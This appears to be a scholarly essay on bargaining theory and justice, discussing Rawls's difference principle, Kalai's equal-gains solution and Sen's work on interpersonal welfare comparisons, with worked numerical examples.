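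The argument's weakness is that it depends on the order in which citizens consider the pay scales. They don't have to try them one after another, starting with the flattest. If they compare (5, 5) directly with (7, 20), both groups gain, by 2 and 15 units. If they adopt (7, 20) and then consider (8, 14), the more advantaged would lose 6, so a rule against changes that harm anyone would keep them at (7, 20). Citizens who agree to leave equality only by steps that benefit everyone will therefore stop at whichever efficient scheme they consider first. For Rawls that is (8, 14), because he orders the schemes by how much the better-paid receive. Otsuka has pressed this objection, and it seems correct. Requiring that both groups gain from an equal start rules out (5, 24), which gives the less advantaged nothing extra, but it doesn't settle the choice between (8, 14) and (7, 20).

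Robert Nozick had made a related complaint in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagined the less talented offering to cooperate on condition that they get as much as possible, and asked why the more talented couldn't make the same demand. If both groups gain from cooperation, an appeal to mutual benefit doesn't settle whose share to maximize.

### Arguments that don't depend on the route

Rawls has other grounds for choosing (8, 14). One is that it is the efficient scheme closest to equality, and so a natural compromise between efficiency and equality. This holds for two groups but not in general. With three groups, maximin ranks (8, 8, 60) above (7, 9, 9), although the second is far more equal. Anyone who supports the difference principle for its closeness to equality should have doubts about it in such cases.

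*A Theory of Justice* offers a stronger ground in answer to the charge of bias. Rawls argues that a rule giving some weight to the gains of the more advantaged for their own sake would favour them twice, because nature and social circumstances have already favoured them, and that nobody had a prior claim to that extra benefit. This answers Nozick directly, but it relies on a view he rejected, that people have no special claim to what their talents can earn.

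In the later book Rawls also compares what each principle requires of people. Choosing (7, 20) over (8, 14) requires the less advantaged to accept less over their whole lives so that people who already have more can have more still. Rawls considers this demand extreme. The opposite choice requires the more advantaged to give up 6 units, but they keep 14, which is more than the less advantaged have under any of the five schemes. This is probably his best argument for the difference principle. It compares the levels people reach in each final distribution, so it doesn't need a starting point or a sequence of steps.

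The principle still requires the more advantaged to give up 6 units so that the less advantaged can gain 1. Rawls discusses curves with such flat slopes and replies that they are very unlikely in a society with equal liberties, fair opportunity and many possible ways of organizing production. His reply has some merit. If a government could tax away 2 of the more advantaged group's extra 6 units and transfer them to the less advantaged, (9, 18) would be feasible, and it is better for both groups than (8, 14). But his reply is a prediction about societies, and if the slope really is flat, the principle still requires the large sacrifice for the small benefit.

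The rival principle that Rawls takes most seriously maximizes average utility subject to a guaranteed minimum. If the groups are the same size and utility rises in step with primary goods, the average is 11 under (8, 14) and 13.5 under (7, 20). It is 14.5 under (5, 24), but a minimum of 6 would exclude that scheme and leave (7, 20) as the best. A person who thought she was equally likely to belong to either group might reasonably choose this rule. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson has argued that the parties in Rawls's original position would not choose the difference principle. Motchoulski and Smolenski (2019), in *Principles of Collective Choice and Constraints of Fairness*, reply that his models apply standards of individual rationality to collective choices, which begs the question in favour of utilitarianism. The dispute depends largely on whether choosing principles for a whole society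 is like one person's gamble. Carla could sensibly risk having 7 for the chance of having 20. In the actual society, though, one group has 7 and another has 20, and the second group's good result does not compensate anyone in the first.

### Incentives

All these arguments take the five schemes as given, which G. A. Cohen questioned. The total under (8, 14) is 22 units, and the usual explanation for why society can't have (11, 11) instead is that talented people would work less, or choose easier jobs, if they earned no more than anyone else. Cohen replied that this is their own choice. If they really accepted the difference principle, they would do the same work for equal pay. That would make (11, 11) feasible, and the principle would select it.

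Rawls's text provides grounds for a defence. Freedom of occupation is among the basic liberties, so the state can't force anyone into the most productive work, and people may consider pay when choosing their work. He also expects fair opportunity and competition to hold pay differences down. For example, doctors may not form an association to raise their fees by restricting entry to the profession. Lloyd, in *Reciprocity, Self-Interest, and Citizen Virtue in Justice as Fairness*, argues that Cohen misunderstood the aims of the theory, and that citizens of a just society may base decisions about work and investment on their own interests and values.

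Freedom of occupation shows that nobody may compel a surgeon to operate, but it doesn't show that the extra pay she holds out for is just, so Cohen's challenge still has force. A surgeon who declines a job at ordinary pay isn't threatening anyone, any more than the employer who declines to hire Sen's unemployed worker. Yet her ability to decline helps determine which schemes are feasible, and therefore how much inequality the difference principle allows. Rawls keeps unequal bargaining power out of the baseline by starting from equal division, but some of that power still affects the outcome by limiting the feasible schemes.

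## Kalai's equal-gains solution, 1975 to the present

While philosophers argued about Rawls, game theorists worked on a different fault in Nash's rule, which is that a person can lose when the group's options improve. Suppose Eva and Finn both have a baseline of 0 and share 10 units of welfare, but Eva can't receive more than 6 units and Finn can't receive more than 4. Nash's rule selects (6, 4), with Eva's welfare first, because that division has the largest product, 24. If the limit on Finn disappears, every earlier division is still possible, and so are new ones such as (5, 5). The product at (5, 5) is 25, so Nash's rule now selects that division and Eva loses a unit.

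In *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975) partly remedied this by replacing contraction independence with the condition that a person must not lose from new options that leave everyone else's best possible result unchanged. That condition doesn't protect Eva, because Finn's best possible result rises from 4 to 10. She loses even more under their solution than under Nash's. In *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations*, Kalai (1977) made the stronger requirement that nobody lose whenever the feasible set grows. To meet it, he gave up scale invariance, which the 1975 solution kept.

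### The theorem and its proof

Kıbrıs states the result for the equal-gains rule with four conditions. Two of them are weak efficiency (no feasible outcome would make everyone better off) and the symmetry condition from Nash's list. The other two are:

- *Translation invariance*: if we add a constant to all of one person's welfare numbers, including her baseline, her result rises by that constant and nobody else's changes.
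- *Strong monotonicity*: if the feasible set grows and the baselines stay the same, nobody ends up with less.

The equal-gains rule meets all four conditions. It meets the last one because any equal gain that was feasible before is still feasible afterwards. Showing that no other rule meets all four is harder, but the proof for two people is short. Ana and Ben, who share 20 units from baselines of 2 and 12, can illustrate it. The proof starts with any rule that satisfies the four conditions.

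1. Translation invariance lets us subtract the baselines. Ana and Ben now start at (0, 0) with 6 units to share, and the equal-gains outcome is (3, 3).
2. Draw the square with corners (0, 0), (3, 0), (0, 3) and (3, 3). By free disposal, every point in it is feasible.
3. Treat the square as a bargaining problem of its own. It looks the same from both sides, so symmetry requires equal results, and weak efficiency excludes any equal pair below (3, 3).
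4. Bring back the other feasible outcomes. By strong monotonicity neither person may now get less than 3, and with 6 units in total neither can get more. The rule must choose (3, 3), which is (5, 15) once we add the baselines back.

The last step works because Ana can't get more than 3 unless Ben gets less. In Eva and Finn's original problem, the same steps show only that each of them gets at least 4, which is true of both (4, 4) and (6, 4). Suppose the rule chose (6, 4), and the feasible set then grew to include (5, 5), along with the lotteries and free disposal that it makes possible. In the larger set, neither person can get more than 5 unless the other gets less, so the four steps require (5, 5). But then adding options would reduce what Eva gets from 6 to 5, which strong monotonicity forbids. If the rule gave her a smaller amount above 4, such as 4.2, adding (4.1, 4.1) would lead to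 the same contradiction. So the rule must choose (4, 4).

The proof relies mainly on strong monotonicity, but the equal-levels rule also meets that condition, along with weak efficiency and symmetry, if people can dispose of as much welfare as they like. It fails only translation invariance. Suppose Ana and Ben each have a baseline of 2 and the total is 10. Both rules give (5, 5). Adding 10 to all of Ben's numbers produces the original case. Translation invariance then requires (5, 15), but the equal-levels rule gives (10, 10). Someone who prefers (10, 10) can therefore accept all of Kalai's conditions except translation invariance.

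Translation invariance also prevents a rule from favoring the person who starts ahead. Rachmilevitch (2012) describes such a rule in *Gradual Negotiations and Proportional Solutions*. It divides the gain equally when the two baselines are close, but otherwise gives the person with the higher baseline twice as much as the other. For Ana and Ben this could produce (4, 16). An egalitarian could reverse the ratio and get (6, 14). Both versions meet the other three conditions, but translation invariance excludes them because it doesn't let the division of the gain depend on who started ahead.

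### Unequal weights

Kalai's own theorem covers a larger family of rules, because it doesn't assume symmetry. A *proportional solution* fixes a positive weight $p_i$ for each person in advance and chooses

$$u = d + t\,p$$

with $t$ as large as the feasible set allows. Equal weights give the equal-gains rule. Weights of 2 for Ana and 1 for Ben divide their 6 units into gains of 4 and 2, so the outcome is (6, 14). Such weights might make sense if Ana were negotiating for two people and Ben only for himself. In the version of the theorem that Carvalho (2021), in *Proportional Bargaining Solutions, Strictly Comprehensive Sets and the Axiom of Continuity*, restates, one condition is that doubling all the feasible gains doubles everyone's result. This keeps the ratio of gains the same in small deals and large ones.

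Fixed weights are a poor way to help people who start with little, because they can't adjust to people's levels when the total or the baselines change. To reach (8, 12), the maximin outcome with voluntary participation, Ana's weight would have to be 1 and Ben's 0. Rachmilevitch notes that allowing zero weights brings in the *dictatorial* solutions, under which one person receives the entire gain. The label fits poorly here, since Ana still has less than Ben. It fits better if the total rises to 100, when the same weights give (88, 12), whereas maximin gives (50, 50).

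### Waste and its repair

At (4, 4) Eva goes without 2 units that she could have had without reducing Finn's share. No rule can always avoid such waste and also make sure that nobody loses from new options. With the original limits, the only efficient outcome is (6, 4), and with the limits swapped, it is (4, 6). Removing the limits gives a feasible set that contains both of the smaller ones. Strong monotonicity would then require at least 6 units for each person, but there are only 10.

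Many problems don't require this choice. Carvalho distinguishes free disposal from a stricter property, under which one person's loss along the edge of the feasible set always permits someone else's gain. This property holds when people bargain over something they all want more of, such as money, and equal gains are then fully efficient. The waste appears when one person can benefit from something that is no use to the other, or when a person has reached a limit, as Finn has. Free disposal matters mostly for the proof, since it puts the square inside the feasible set. Roth (1979), in *Proportional Solutions to the Bargaining Problem*, extended Kalai's result to feasible sets without free disposal. *n-Person Nonconvex Bargaining* uses extensions of Kalai's axioms to derive *efficient proportional solutions*, which cover problems in which people can't or won't use lotteries.

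The usual repair is a lexicographic rule, which equalizes gains first and then gives more to whoever can still gain without making the other worse off, so Eva gets 6 and Finn gets 4. This brings back the problem Kalai set out to remove, since Eva drops to 5 when the limit on Finn disappears. It also violates his step-by-step condition, which requires that bargaining in stages give the same final result as bargaining all at once.

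Rachmilevitch points out that the repaired rule is also discontinuous. It leaves Eva at 4 if Finn would lose a hundredth of a unit by her rising to 6, but raises her to 6 if he would lose nothing. An arbitrator who can't estimate welfare to the nearest hundredth can't apply the rule with any confidence.

Equal gains can also require one person to give up a lot even when nothing is wasted. Suppose Eva could get as much as 10 units and Finn as much as 2, and each unit Finn gets reduces Eva's gain by 5. The equal-gains rule gives each of them about 1.67. Tossing a coin to decide who gets everything would give Eva 5 on average and Finn 1. Karos and Rachmilevitch (2019), in *The midpoint-constrained egalitarian bargaining solution*, propose the feasible outcome closest to equal gains that gives each of $n$ people at least one $n$th of her best possible result. Here only 5 for Eva and 1 for Finn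 qualifies. Their proposal protects Eva but gives up the equality that was the reason for choosing the rule, and an egalitarian might reasonably prefer 1.67 each.

### How the baseline reaches the result

When people can pass welfare to each other unit for unit, a simple formula shows how much of the baseline survives an agreement. Let $n$ people share a total $T$, and let everyone gain the same amount $g$. Then $u_i = d_i + g$ for each person. Adding these equations up gives $T = \sum_j d_j + ng$, so

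$$u_i = d_i + \frac{T - \sum_j d_j}{n}$$

Writing $\bar d$ for the average baseline, we can rearrange this as

$$u_i = \frac{T}{n} + (d_i - \bar d)$$

Under the equal-gains rule, each person gets an equal share of the total, plus the full amount by which her baseline exceeds the average or minus the full amount by which it falls short. Ana and Ben's equal share is 10 and their average baseline is 7. Ana's baseline is 5 below that average, so she gets 10 − 5 = 5, and Ben's is 5 above it, so he gets 10 + 5 = 15. The equal-levels rule would give each of them 10.

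| Baselines (Ana, Ben) | Equal-gains outcome | Ben's lead |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 12) | (5, 15) | 10 |
| (2, 14): Ben's rises by 2 | (4, 16) | 12 |
| (4, 14): both rise by 2 | (5, 15) | 10 |
| (0, 14): 2 units move from Ana's to Ben's | (3, 17) | 14 |

Differences between people's baselines carry over in full to their results, whatever the total. In a group of $n$ people, an extra unit of baseline raises a person's result by $1 - 1/n$ and lowers each other person's by $1/n$. She keeps half of the unit in a group of two, nine tenths in a group of ten, and nearly all of it in a large society. If the unit comes out of someone else's baseline, the average baseline doesn't change, and she keeps all of it in a group of any size.

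When welfare can't be transferred one for one, an extra unit of baseline changes the two people's results by different amounts. The difference between their results still changes by one unit, because equal gains preserve the difference between the baselines. Suppose giving Ana one unit takes two from Ben. An extra unit of baseline for Ben then raises his result by two thirds and lowers hers by one third. An extra unit of baseline for Ana raises her result by one third and lowers his by two thirds.

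This gives people a reason to improve their baselines even if they never expect to fall back on them. Ben would sacrifice up to 1 unit to raise his baseline from 12 to 14, because he would then get 16 instead of 15. If Ana then raises hers by the same amount, the agreement returns to (5, 15), and both are worse off by whatever they sacrificed. Nash's rule gives the same outcomes here, so it creates the same incentive.

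### Sensitivity to the baseline as an axiom

Kalai's conditions concern changes in the feasible set, but later theorists derived the equal-gains rule from conditions on changes in the baseline. In 1987 the economist William Thomson proposed that a person should not lose when their baseline rises and, as a stronger requirement, that nobody else should gain. His survey *On the axiomatic theory of bargaining* (2022) calls conditions of the first kind self-regarding and conditions of the second kind other-regarding. The equal-gains rule meets both conditions. Nash's rule meets the first but can violate the second when there are three or more people, so a rise in Ben's baseline could benefit a third person.

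Rachmilevitch (2011), in *Disagreement point axioms and the egalitarian bargaining solution*, strengthens the self-regarding condition to require that a person whose baseline rises does strictly better. For two people, this condition, contraction independence and some standard requirements leave only the equal-gains rule, provided that neither person can gain along the edge of the feasible set without the other losing. Nash's rule fails the condition because its outcome sometimes stays the same when a baseline rises. Suppose Eva and Finn can reach (5, 5) from baselines of 0, and either could get more only if the other lost twice as much. If Eva's baseline rises to 1, the outcome under Nash's rule stays at (5, 5), while the equal-gains outcome moves to about (5.33, 4.33). Someone worried about the influence of unequal baselines would count this in favour of Nash's rule.

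Bossert (1994), in *Disagreement point monotonicity, transfer responsiveness, and the egalitarian bargaining solution*, considers groups of at least three people in which one person's baseline rises and another's falls. He calls this a transfer of bargaining power. His condition, *strong transfer responsiveness*, has two parts:

- The person whose baseline rises must not lose, and the person whose baseline falls must not gain.
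- No bystander may gain more than the first person or lose more than the second.

Bossert proves that only the equal-gains rule satisfies this condition along with continuity, weak efficiency and voluntary participation. The main step is to show that, given continuity, the condition amounts to requiring that when one person's baseline rises, everyone else loses the same amount.

An example shows why equal gains follow. Suppose Eva, Finn and Grace have baselines of 0 and share 12 units, and a rule gives them 6, 2 and 4. If Grace's baseline rises to 11, voluntary participation guarantees her at least 11, so at most 1 unit is left for Eva, who loses at least 5. Finn must lose as much as Eva, but he had only 2, so he would end up below his baseline, which voluntary participation forbids. The same argument excludes any division in which one person gains more than another.

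Bossert also checks whether his theorem needs each of its conditions, and one of his test cases is the equal-levels rule. Voluntary participation is the only condition the rule fails, just as translation invariance is the only one it fails in Kalai's theorem. It satisfies strong transfer responsiveness trivially, because changing a baseline has no effect on anyone under this rule. Neither theorem shows that someone who cares about equality should measure it from the baseline, because the condition that excludes equal levels already protects the baseline in some way.

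Two further characterizations concern uncertainty. Chun and Thomson suppose that people don't yet know their baselines, and require that everyone do at least as well by agreeing now, using average baselines, as by waiting. Suppose Ben's baseline is equally likely to be 8 or 16, while Ana's is 2. Waiting leads to (7, 13) or (3, 17), an average of (5, 15), which is the same as agreeing now with Ben's average baseline of 12. With a curved feasible set, agreeing now can be better for both. Bossert and Peters use a weaker form of this condition to characterize Kalai's proportional solutions in *Individual disagreement point concavity and the bargaining problem* (2022, first published online in 2021).

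Rachmilevitch instead supposes that people know their baselines but not whether some additional options will become available. They would like a temporary contract that protects them if the talks collapse. Such a contract is hard to sign if it affects the final terms, since each side will push for a version that favors it. The equal-gains rule avoids this problem because raising both baselines equally doesn't change the final outcome. Ana and Ben could agree on (3, 13) as a fallback and still end at (5, 15). Rachmilevitch proves that if a rule always permits a temporary contract that leaves the final terms unchanged, and also meets voluntary participation, translation invariance and continuity in the feasible set, it must be a proportional solution.

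### From negotiation to justice

Kıbrıs warns that an axiom need not be desirable in every application. A condition can be reasonable for negotiations but unreasonable as a principle of justice. In a negotiation, it makes sense for Ben's result to rise with his baseline, because a higher baseline means he loses less by walking out and can hold out for more. Bossert appeals to bargaining power in this way when he introduces the conditions on the baseline, but he also describes the protection of bystanders as a "fairness condition". That protection may well be fair to the bystanders, but this doesn't make it fair for the transfer itself to affect the outcome.

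Suppose Finn steals seed from Eva, lowering her baseline by 3 units and raising his by 3. If welfare can be transferred unit for unit, the equal-gains rule then lowers Eva's result by 3 and raises Finn's by 3. Grace, who was not involved, gets the same result as before. If a court returns the seed, the rule gives Eva her 3 units back. Most people would object to the effect of the theft and welcome the effect of the court's decision, but strong transfer responsiveness applies to both in the same way because it refers only to the numbers.

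Even an honestly acquired baseline doesn't settle whether the strict condition is fair. Suppose Ben raises his baseline from 12 to 14 by working harder on his own land. If he is entitled to those 14 units, he should not end up with less. But (5, 15) already gives him more than 14, and the strict condition still requires him to get more than 15. The best argument for this is that an agreement now adds only 4 units instead of 6, and (5, 15) would give Ana 3 of the 4. If the two contribute equally to the extra 4 units, each has a good claim to half. This seems right for two established firms dividing the profit of a joint venture. As a general principle, it assumes that justice concerns only the extra units, which a defender of equal levels denies.

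Strong monotonicity is more appealing as a principle of justice, since it lets everyone share in an improvement. But the equal-levels rule meets it too, and Eva's case raises a doubt about the principle. She could have 6 units at first only because nobody could give Finn more than 4. Once that limit is gone, it's hard to see what complaint she would have about (5, 5). Under the equal-gains rule, she avoids a loss because she never receives the 2 extra units, and withholding them helps nobody. In a negotiation, withholding them has a practical purpose, because someone who expects to lose from a new option will try to block it. That reason is weaker where the institution applying the rule can remove the limit without Eva's cooperation.

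Translation invariance suits some institutions better than others. An arbitrator in a commercial dispute usually shouldn't consider which partner is richer, and translation invariance prevents this by requiring the same division of the gain wherever the partners started. A legislature designing a tax system has good reason to consider who is richer. Even if it knows that Ana has 2 units and Ben has 12, translation invariance requires it to divide the next 6 units exactly as it would if they both had 2.

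## What each rule must know about people, 1970 to the present

Translation invariance restricts the information that a rule can use. Amartya Sen had already developed a general way to study such restrictions in his 1970 book *Collective Choice and Social Welfare*, which contains his case of the unemployed worker.

Sen was responding to a theorem that Kenneth Arrow published in 1951. Arrow considered rules that rank a society's options using only each person's own order of preference. He proved that no such rule can meet a few modest conditions, including that unanimous preferences prevail and no one person dictates the ranking. Economists had largely stopped comparing different people's welfare by then, partly because Lionel Robbins had dismissed such comparisons as meaningless in the 1930s. (According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Robbins later explained that he had only meant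 to clarify the comparisons' normative status.) Sen showed that Arrow's result depends on leaving these comparisons out. He also distinguished several kinds of comparison, and the two egalitarian rules need different ones.

### Permitted changes of scale

Sen specifies which changes to people's welfare numbers don't alter what the numbers mean, then requires a rule to give the same answer after each of those changes. In *On Weights and Measures* (1977), he describes such requirements as making certain kinds of information "inadmissible".

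Thermometers have similar limits. Suppose two towns use thermometers with degrees of the same size, but nobody knows where either maker put the zero. The readings show which town warmed up more between morning and noon, but not which is warmer. If both towns instead use the same model of thermometer, with unevenly spaced marks, the readings show which town is warmer, but they don't always show which warmed up more.

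D'Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, define the corresponding kinds of welfare information by the changes they permit:

- *No comparability*: each person's numbers may go through a different increasing function, $u_i \to \varphi_i(u_i)$.
- *Level comparability*: everyone's numbers may go through the same increasing function, $u_i \to \varphi(u_i)$.
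- *Unit comparability*: each person's numbers may shift by a different constant, but they all stretch by the same positive factor, $u_i \to \alpha_i + \beta u_i$.
- *Full comparability*: everyone's numbers shift by the same constant and stretch by the same positive factor, $u_i \to \alpha + \beta u_i$.

The more changes to people's welfare numbers we permit, the less information a rule can use. Level comparability permits us to square everyone's numbers, provided none are negative, but not to add 10 to one person's numbers alone. Unit comparability permits the addition but not the squaring, so neither kind of information includes the other.

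### Ana and Ben on other scales

Ana and Ben's case shows that the same holds for the information the two rules need. They again share 20 units, with baselines of 2 and 12. For each row of the table, we change the scale, apply the rule to the new numbers, and convert the answer back to the original units.

| Change of scale | Equal gains | Equal levels |
|---|---|---|
| None | (5, 15) | (10, 10) |
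| Add 10 to Ana's numbers | (5, 15) | (5, 15) |
| Square both people's numbers | (6.5, 13.5) | (10, 10) |
| Double Ana's numbers | (4, 16) | about (6.7, 13.3) |
| Double both people's numbers | (5, 15) | (10, 10) |

Adding 10 to Ana's welfare numbers does not change the outcome that the equal-gains rule selects, as translation invariance requires. But the equal-levels rule then selects the outcome where Ana's original number is 5 and Ben's is 15, because Ana's 5 has become 15 and the two appear equally well off.

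Squaring has the opposite effect. Equal numbers have equal squares, so (10, 10) still gives Ana and Ben equal levels. Gains are equal on the new scale when $a^2 - 4 = b^2 - 144$, where $a$ and $b$ are Ana's and Ben's results in the original units. Since $a + b = 20$, Ben's lead must be 7 rather than 10. Squaring stretches the upper part of the scale, where Ben is, so his gains count as larger and the rule gives him less.

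Doubling Ana's numbers changes the answer under both rules, because it changes how her level and her gains compare with Ben's. Under either rule, an arbitrator who learned that each original unit did twice as much for Ana as he had thought would give her fewer of those units.

Voluntary participation adds nothing to these requirements. An arbitrator applies it by comparing Ben's welfare under an agreement with his own baseline, and no increasing change of scale affects that comparison. Maximin with voluntary participation therefore still gives (8, 12) after squaring.

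### From levels to leximin

Peter Hammond showed in 1976 that a simple principle about conflicts between two people leads to leximin. Suppose one person is worse off than another under both of two options, they prefer different options, and nobody else's welfare is affected. Hammond's equity principle requires that the option preferred by the better-off person not rank above the other. This extends to larger groups the preference for equality that Sen used to choose (3, 2) over (10, 1). In the version that d'Aspremont and Gevers prove, the worse-off person's preference strictly prevails. Leximin is then the only rule that also satisfies three further conditions:

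- *Strong Pareto*: an option is better if it is better for someone and worse for nobody.
- *Anonymity*: exchanging people's welfare numbers doesn't change the ranking.
- *Independence*: the ranking of two options depends only on people's welfare under those two options.

The principle concerns conflicts between two people, but applying it repeatedly covers much larger ones. Suppose three people are at (1, 10, 10). If the first gains half a unit and the second loses 7, the result is (1.5, 3, 10), which is better under the principle. If the first gains another half unit and the third loses 7, the result is (2, 3, 3), which is better again. So (2, 3, 3) is better than (1, 10, 10), although two people lose 7 units each and one gains only 1. The conclusion would be the same with a million better-off people, even if the worst-off person gained only a millionth of a unit at each step. *Equity in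 Two Person Situations* (Hammond 1979) generalized this kind of extension by showing that, given independence and comparisons of levels, a standard of equity that governs two-person conflicts also governs all others.

D'Aspremont and Gevers show that level comparability leaves few alternatives to Hammond's principle, extreme as that principle may seem. In the earlier choice between (1, 10) and (2, 3), a single increasing function can turn 1, 2, 3 and 10 into 0, 99, 99.5 and 100. The choice is then between (0, 100) and (99, 99.5), and level comparability requires the same verdict in both cases. A rule that uses only levels therefore can't distinguish a large sacrifice for a small benefit from a small sacrifice for a large benefit.

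If the rule also ignores the welfare of people who are indifferent between the options, then either the worse-off person always wins such conflicts or the better-off person always does. Ruling out a systematic preference for the best-off then leaves leximin. To meet the common complaint that leximin ignores the size of sacrifices, a rule must compare people's gains as well as their levels of welfare.

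### From gains to the utilitarian sum

D'Aspremont and Gevers also prove that if we replace level comparability with unit comparability, and keep strong Pareto, anonymity and independence, the only possible rule is to maximize total welfare. Their proof adapts an argument by the mathematician John Milnor. In the case of Ana and Ben, it has two steps.

1. Compare (5, 15) with (10, 10). Unit comparability lets us subtract 5 from all of Ana's numbers and 10 from all of Ben's, so the choice is now between (0, 5) and (5, 0).
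2. These two options differ only in who has the 5 units. Anonymity, together with the other conditions, makes them equally good.

So (5, 15) and (10, 10) must be equally good too. The same method works for any two options with equal totals, though larger groups may need more steps. If one option has a higher total, it is better by strong Pareto. A planner who can compare gains but not levels cannot tell that (10, 10) is more equal.

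Utilitarians still care how people divide money. If two people get the same welfare from any given income, and each additional unit of income adds less than the one before, then equal incomes give the largest total welfare. But this is not a reason to value equal welfare for its own sake, and the theorem also appears to rule out an equal-gains rule.

### The baseline as a third option

The theorem does not apply to the equal-gains rule because the rule violates independence. Ranking options by the smallest gain, and breaking ties as leximin does, requires only unit comparability and satisfies strong Pareto and anonymity. But the ranking of two options also depends on a third, the baseline. With baselines of 2 and 12, the smallest gain is 3 at (5, 15) and −2 at (10, 10), so (5, 15) is better. If Ben's baseline falls from 12 to 2 and the two options stay the same, the smallest gain is still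 3 at (5, 15) but rises to 8 at (10, 10), so the order reverses.

This matters in the second step of the proof. Anonymity lets us exchange Ana's and Ben's complete records, including their baselines, but we need independence to exchange their numbers at just one option. If Ana started far below Ben, (0, 5) and (5, 0) are very different for someone who measures gains, even though both contain the same two numbers.

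Whether violating independence is a fault depends on whether the baseline is relevant. The condition's usual name, "independence of irrelevant alternatives", makes it sound harmless. In *On the informational basis of social choice*, Fleurbaey (2003) calls it "independence of other alternatives" instead, because everyone agrees to disregard irrelevant information and the controversial step is to count all other options as irrelevant. What happens if the talks fail is relevant to a negotiation, but it may be irrelevant to justice, for example if Ben's baseline comes from fencing off the only well.

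Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, split the requirement into two parts. Under the first, a choice may not depend on preferences about unavailable options. Under the second, the ranking of two available options may not depend on what else is available. The equal-gains rule can meet the first part because the parties can always bring about the baseline by refusing to agree, but it then has to violate the second. This departure is smaller than it first appears, since the rule needs no information about options that the group couldn't bring about.

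Utilitarians also rely on third options, though less openly. Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, considers a planner who can only rank gains and losses by size. Suppose a policy benefits Eva by more than it harms Finn, and harms Finn by more than it harms Grace. If the amounts are 9, 4 and 3, the policy raises total welfare. If they are 5, 4 and 3, it lowers total welfare, but the ranking is the same. To tell which is the case, the planner can look for a third outcome that is better for Finn than the present one by exactly the amount Grace loses. Finn's drop from that outcome to the new policy equals the two losses combined, and the planner can compare it with Eva's gain. Roberts proves that without such outcomes, the only rule that satisfies conditions like Arrow's counts two people equally and ignores everyone else, however large the society.

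Utilitarianism and the equal-gains rule still use third options differently. A utilitarian planner uses other options to help measure gains and losses, and can ignore those options once the measurements are known. Under the equal-gains rule, Ben's baseline still affects the result after we know everything about his welfare at (5, 15) and (10, 10). A defender of equal gains therefore has to explain why the baseline in particular deserves this special role.

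### Which comparison is easier to make

Levels of welfare are easy to compare at the extremes. We can say that a destitute person is worse off than a comfortable one without measuring how much worse off, and maximin requires only comparisons of this kind. Roberts similarly argues that it is easy to understand what we mean when we say one person is better off than another, but less clear what we mean by "three times as well off".

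But some comparisons of gains are just as easy. In Sen's example, Nero surely gained less from the burning of Rome than the other Romans together lost. Gains are also more practical to compare when an agreement affects only a small part of people's lives. Two firms that share the profit of a joint venture can measure what each gains from it, but it's unclear what it would mean for one firm to have a higher level of welfare than the other. Even when the parties are people, an arbitrator who compares their levels has to consider their health, families and work, most of which the agreement may leave unchanged.

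Mistakes in comparing people's welfare affect the two rules differently. Suppose an arbitrator knows only that one unit on Ana's scale is worth between half a unit and two units on Ben's. The equal-gains rule then gives Ana between 4 and 6 of the original units. Even a very large mistake would leave her between 2 and 8, because neither she nor Ben may fall below the baseline. If the arbitrator instead compares levels and may place Ana up to 4 units too high or too low relative to Ben, the equal-levels rule gives her between 8 and 12, and a larger mistake could move her outside that range. The limit under the equal-gains rule comes from voluntary participation rather than from equalizing gains, since maximin with voluntary participation also keeps Ana between 2 and 8. This limit would give little protection if the total were 100 units, because Ana could then receive anything from 2 to 88.

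Both rules also give people a reason to mislead the arbitrator. If Ana convinces him that each unit benefits her only half as much as it does, she gets 6 under equal gains instead of 5. If she convinces him that she is 4 units worse off than she is, she gets 12 under equal levels instead of 10. Which false claim is easier to detect depends on the case. The arbitrator may be able to learn a firm's gains from its accounts, and he can learn something about a person's level of welfare from their housing and health.

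Sen dealt with uncertainty by ranking two options only when every reasonable scale gives the same order. With the range of units above, ranking by the smallest gain puts (5, 15) ahead of (10, 10) on every scale, because Ben loses under (10, 10). Sen's method doesn't settle whether (5, 15) is better than (4.5, 15.5). Roberts suggests estimating the missing information instead, which gives a complete ranking but adds some guesswork.

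Fleurbaey objects to choosing a principle on the grounds that the information it needs is easier to get. A utilitarian who learns that only levels are known has no reason to become an egalitarian. She should keep her principle, admit that it is hard to apply, and try to collect the missing data. This seems right, and it applies equally to an egalitarian who cares about levels but can measure only gains. Restrictions on information should exclude what is ethically irrelevant, and Fleurbaey doubts that anyone can easily explain why gains would matter but levels would not.

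John Harsanyi, the economist and defender of utilitarianism, offered one explanation. Suppose you have a small present for one of two boys, a happy one who would love it and an unhappy one who wouldn't care much. Harsanyi would give it to the happy boy, because the giver isn't responsible for the inequality between them. Fleurbaey thinks our intuition reflects the limited setting of gift-giving rather than a general principle of justice. An arbitrator in a commercial dispute could still make Harsanyi's argument, but it would be much less convincing from a government whose policies had helped make one person better off than the other.

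D'Aspremont and Gevers doubted that the two rules really differ in what they must know about people. They thought that someone who accepts any comparisons between people has no natural place to stop short of full comparability. There is a good argument for this when welfare numbers also record preferences among gambles, as Nash's do. Squaring the numbers can change which gamble looks best, so it is no longer permitted, and only the zero and the unit of each person's scale remain open. Two exact matches of level, in which Ana in one situation is as well off as Ben in another, are enough to settle both, so an arbitrator who knew them could also compare gains. But no number of comparisons between gains shows who is better off. Exact matches are also hard to find, and the argument assumes that people's attitudes to risk measure their welfare.

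With full comparability, a planner could apply either egalitarian rule or a compromise, such as average welfare minus a sixth of the gap between two people. Under this compromise, (8, 14) is exactly as good as (10, 10), and so is (6, 18). Roberts points out that the second comparison must follow from the first, because shifting and stretching both people's numbers turns one into the other, so the planner can't become more averse to inequality as it grows.

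### When a scale carries meaning

Kalai's rule applies most clearly when people divide something they can value in money. Rachmilevitch describes the case in which a person's total welfare is her willingness to pay for her share plus her other wealth. One unit of welfare then represents the same amount of money for everyone. Peitler (2024), in *Rational Bargaining*, similarly accepts adding up people's utilities without adjustment when they express willingness to pay. But a common unit of money isn't necessarily a common unit of welfare. Rich people can afford to pay more for whatever they want, so this scale makes their gains look larger than they are. This favours them under a utilitarian rule, but under equal gains it gives them a smaller share than a true scale of welfare would.

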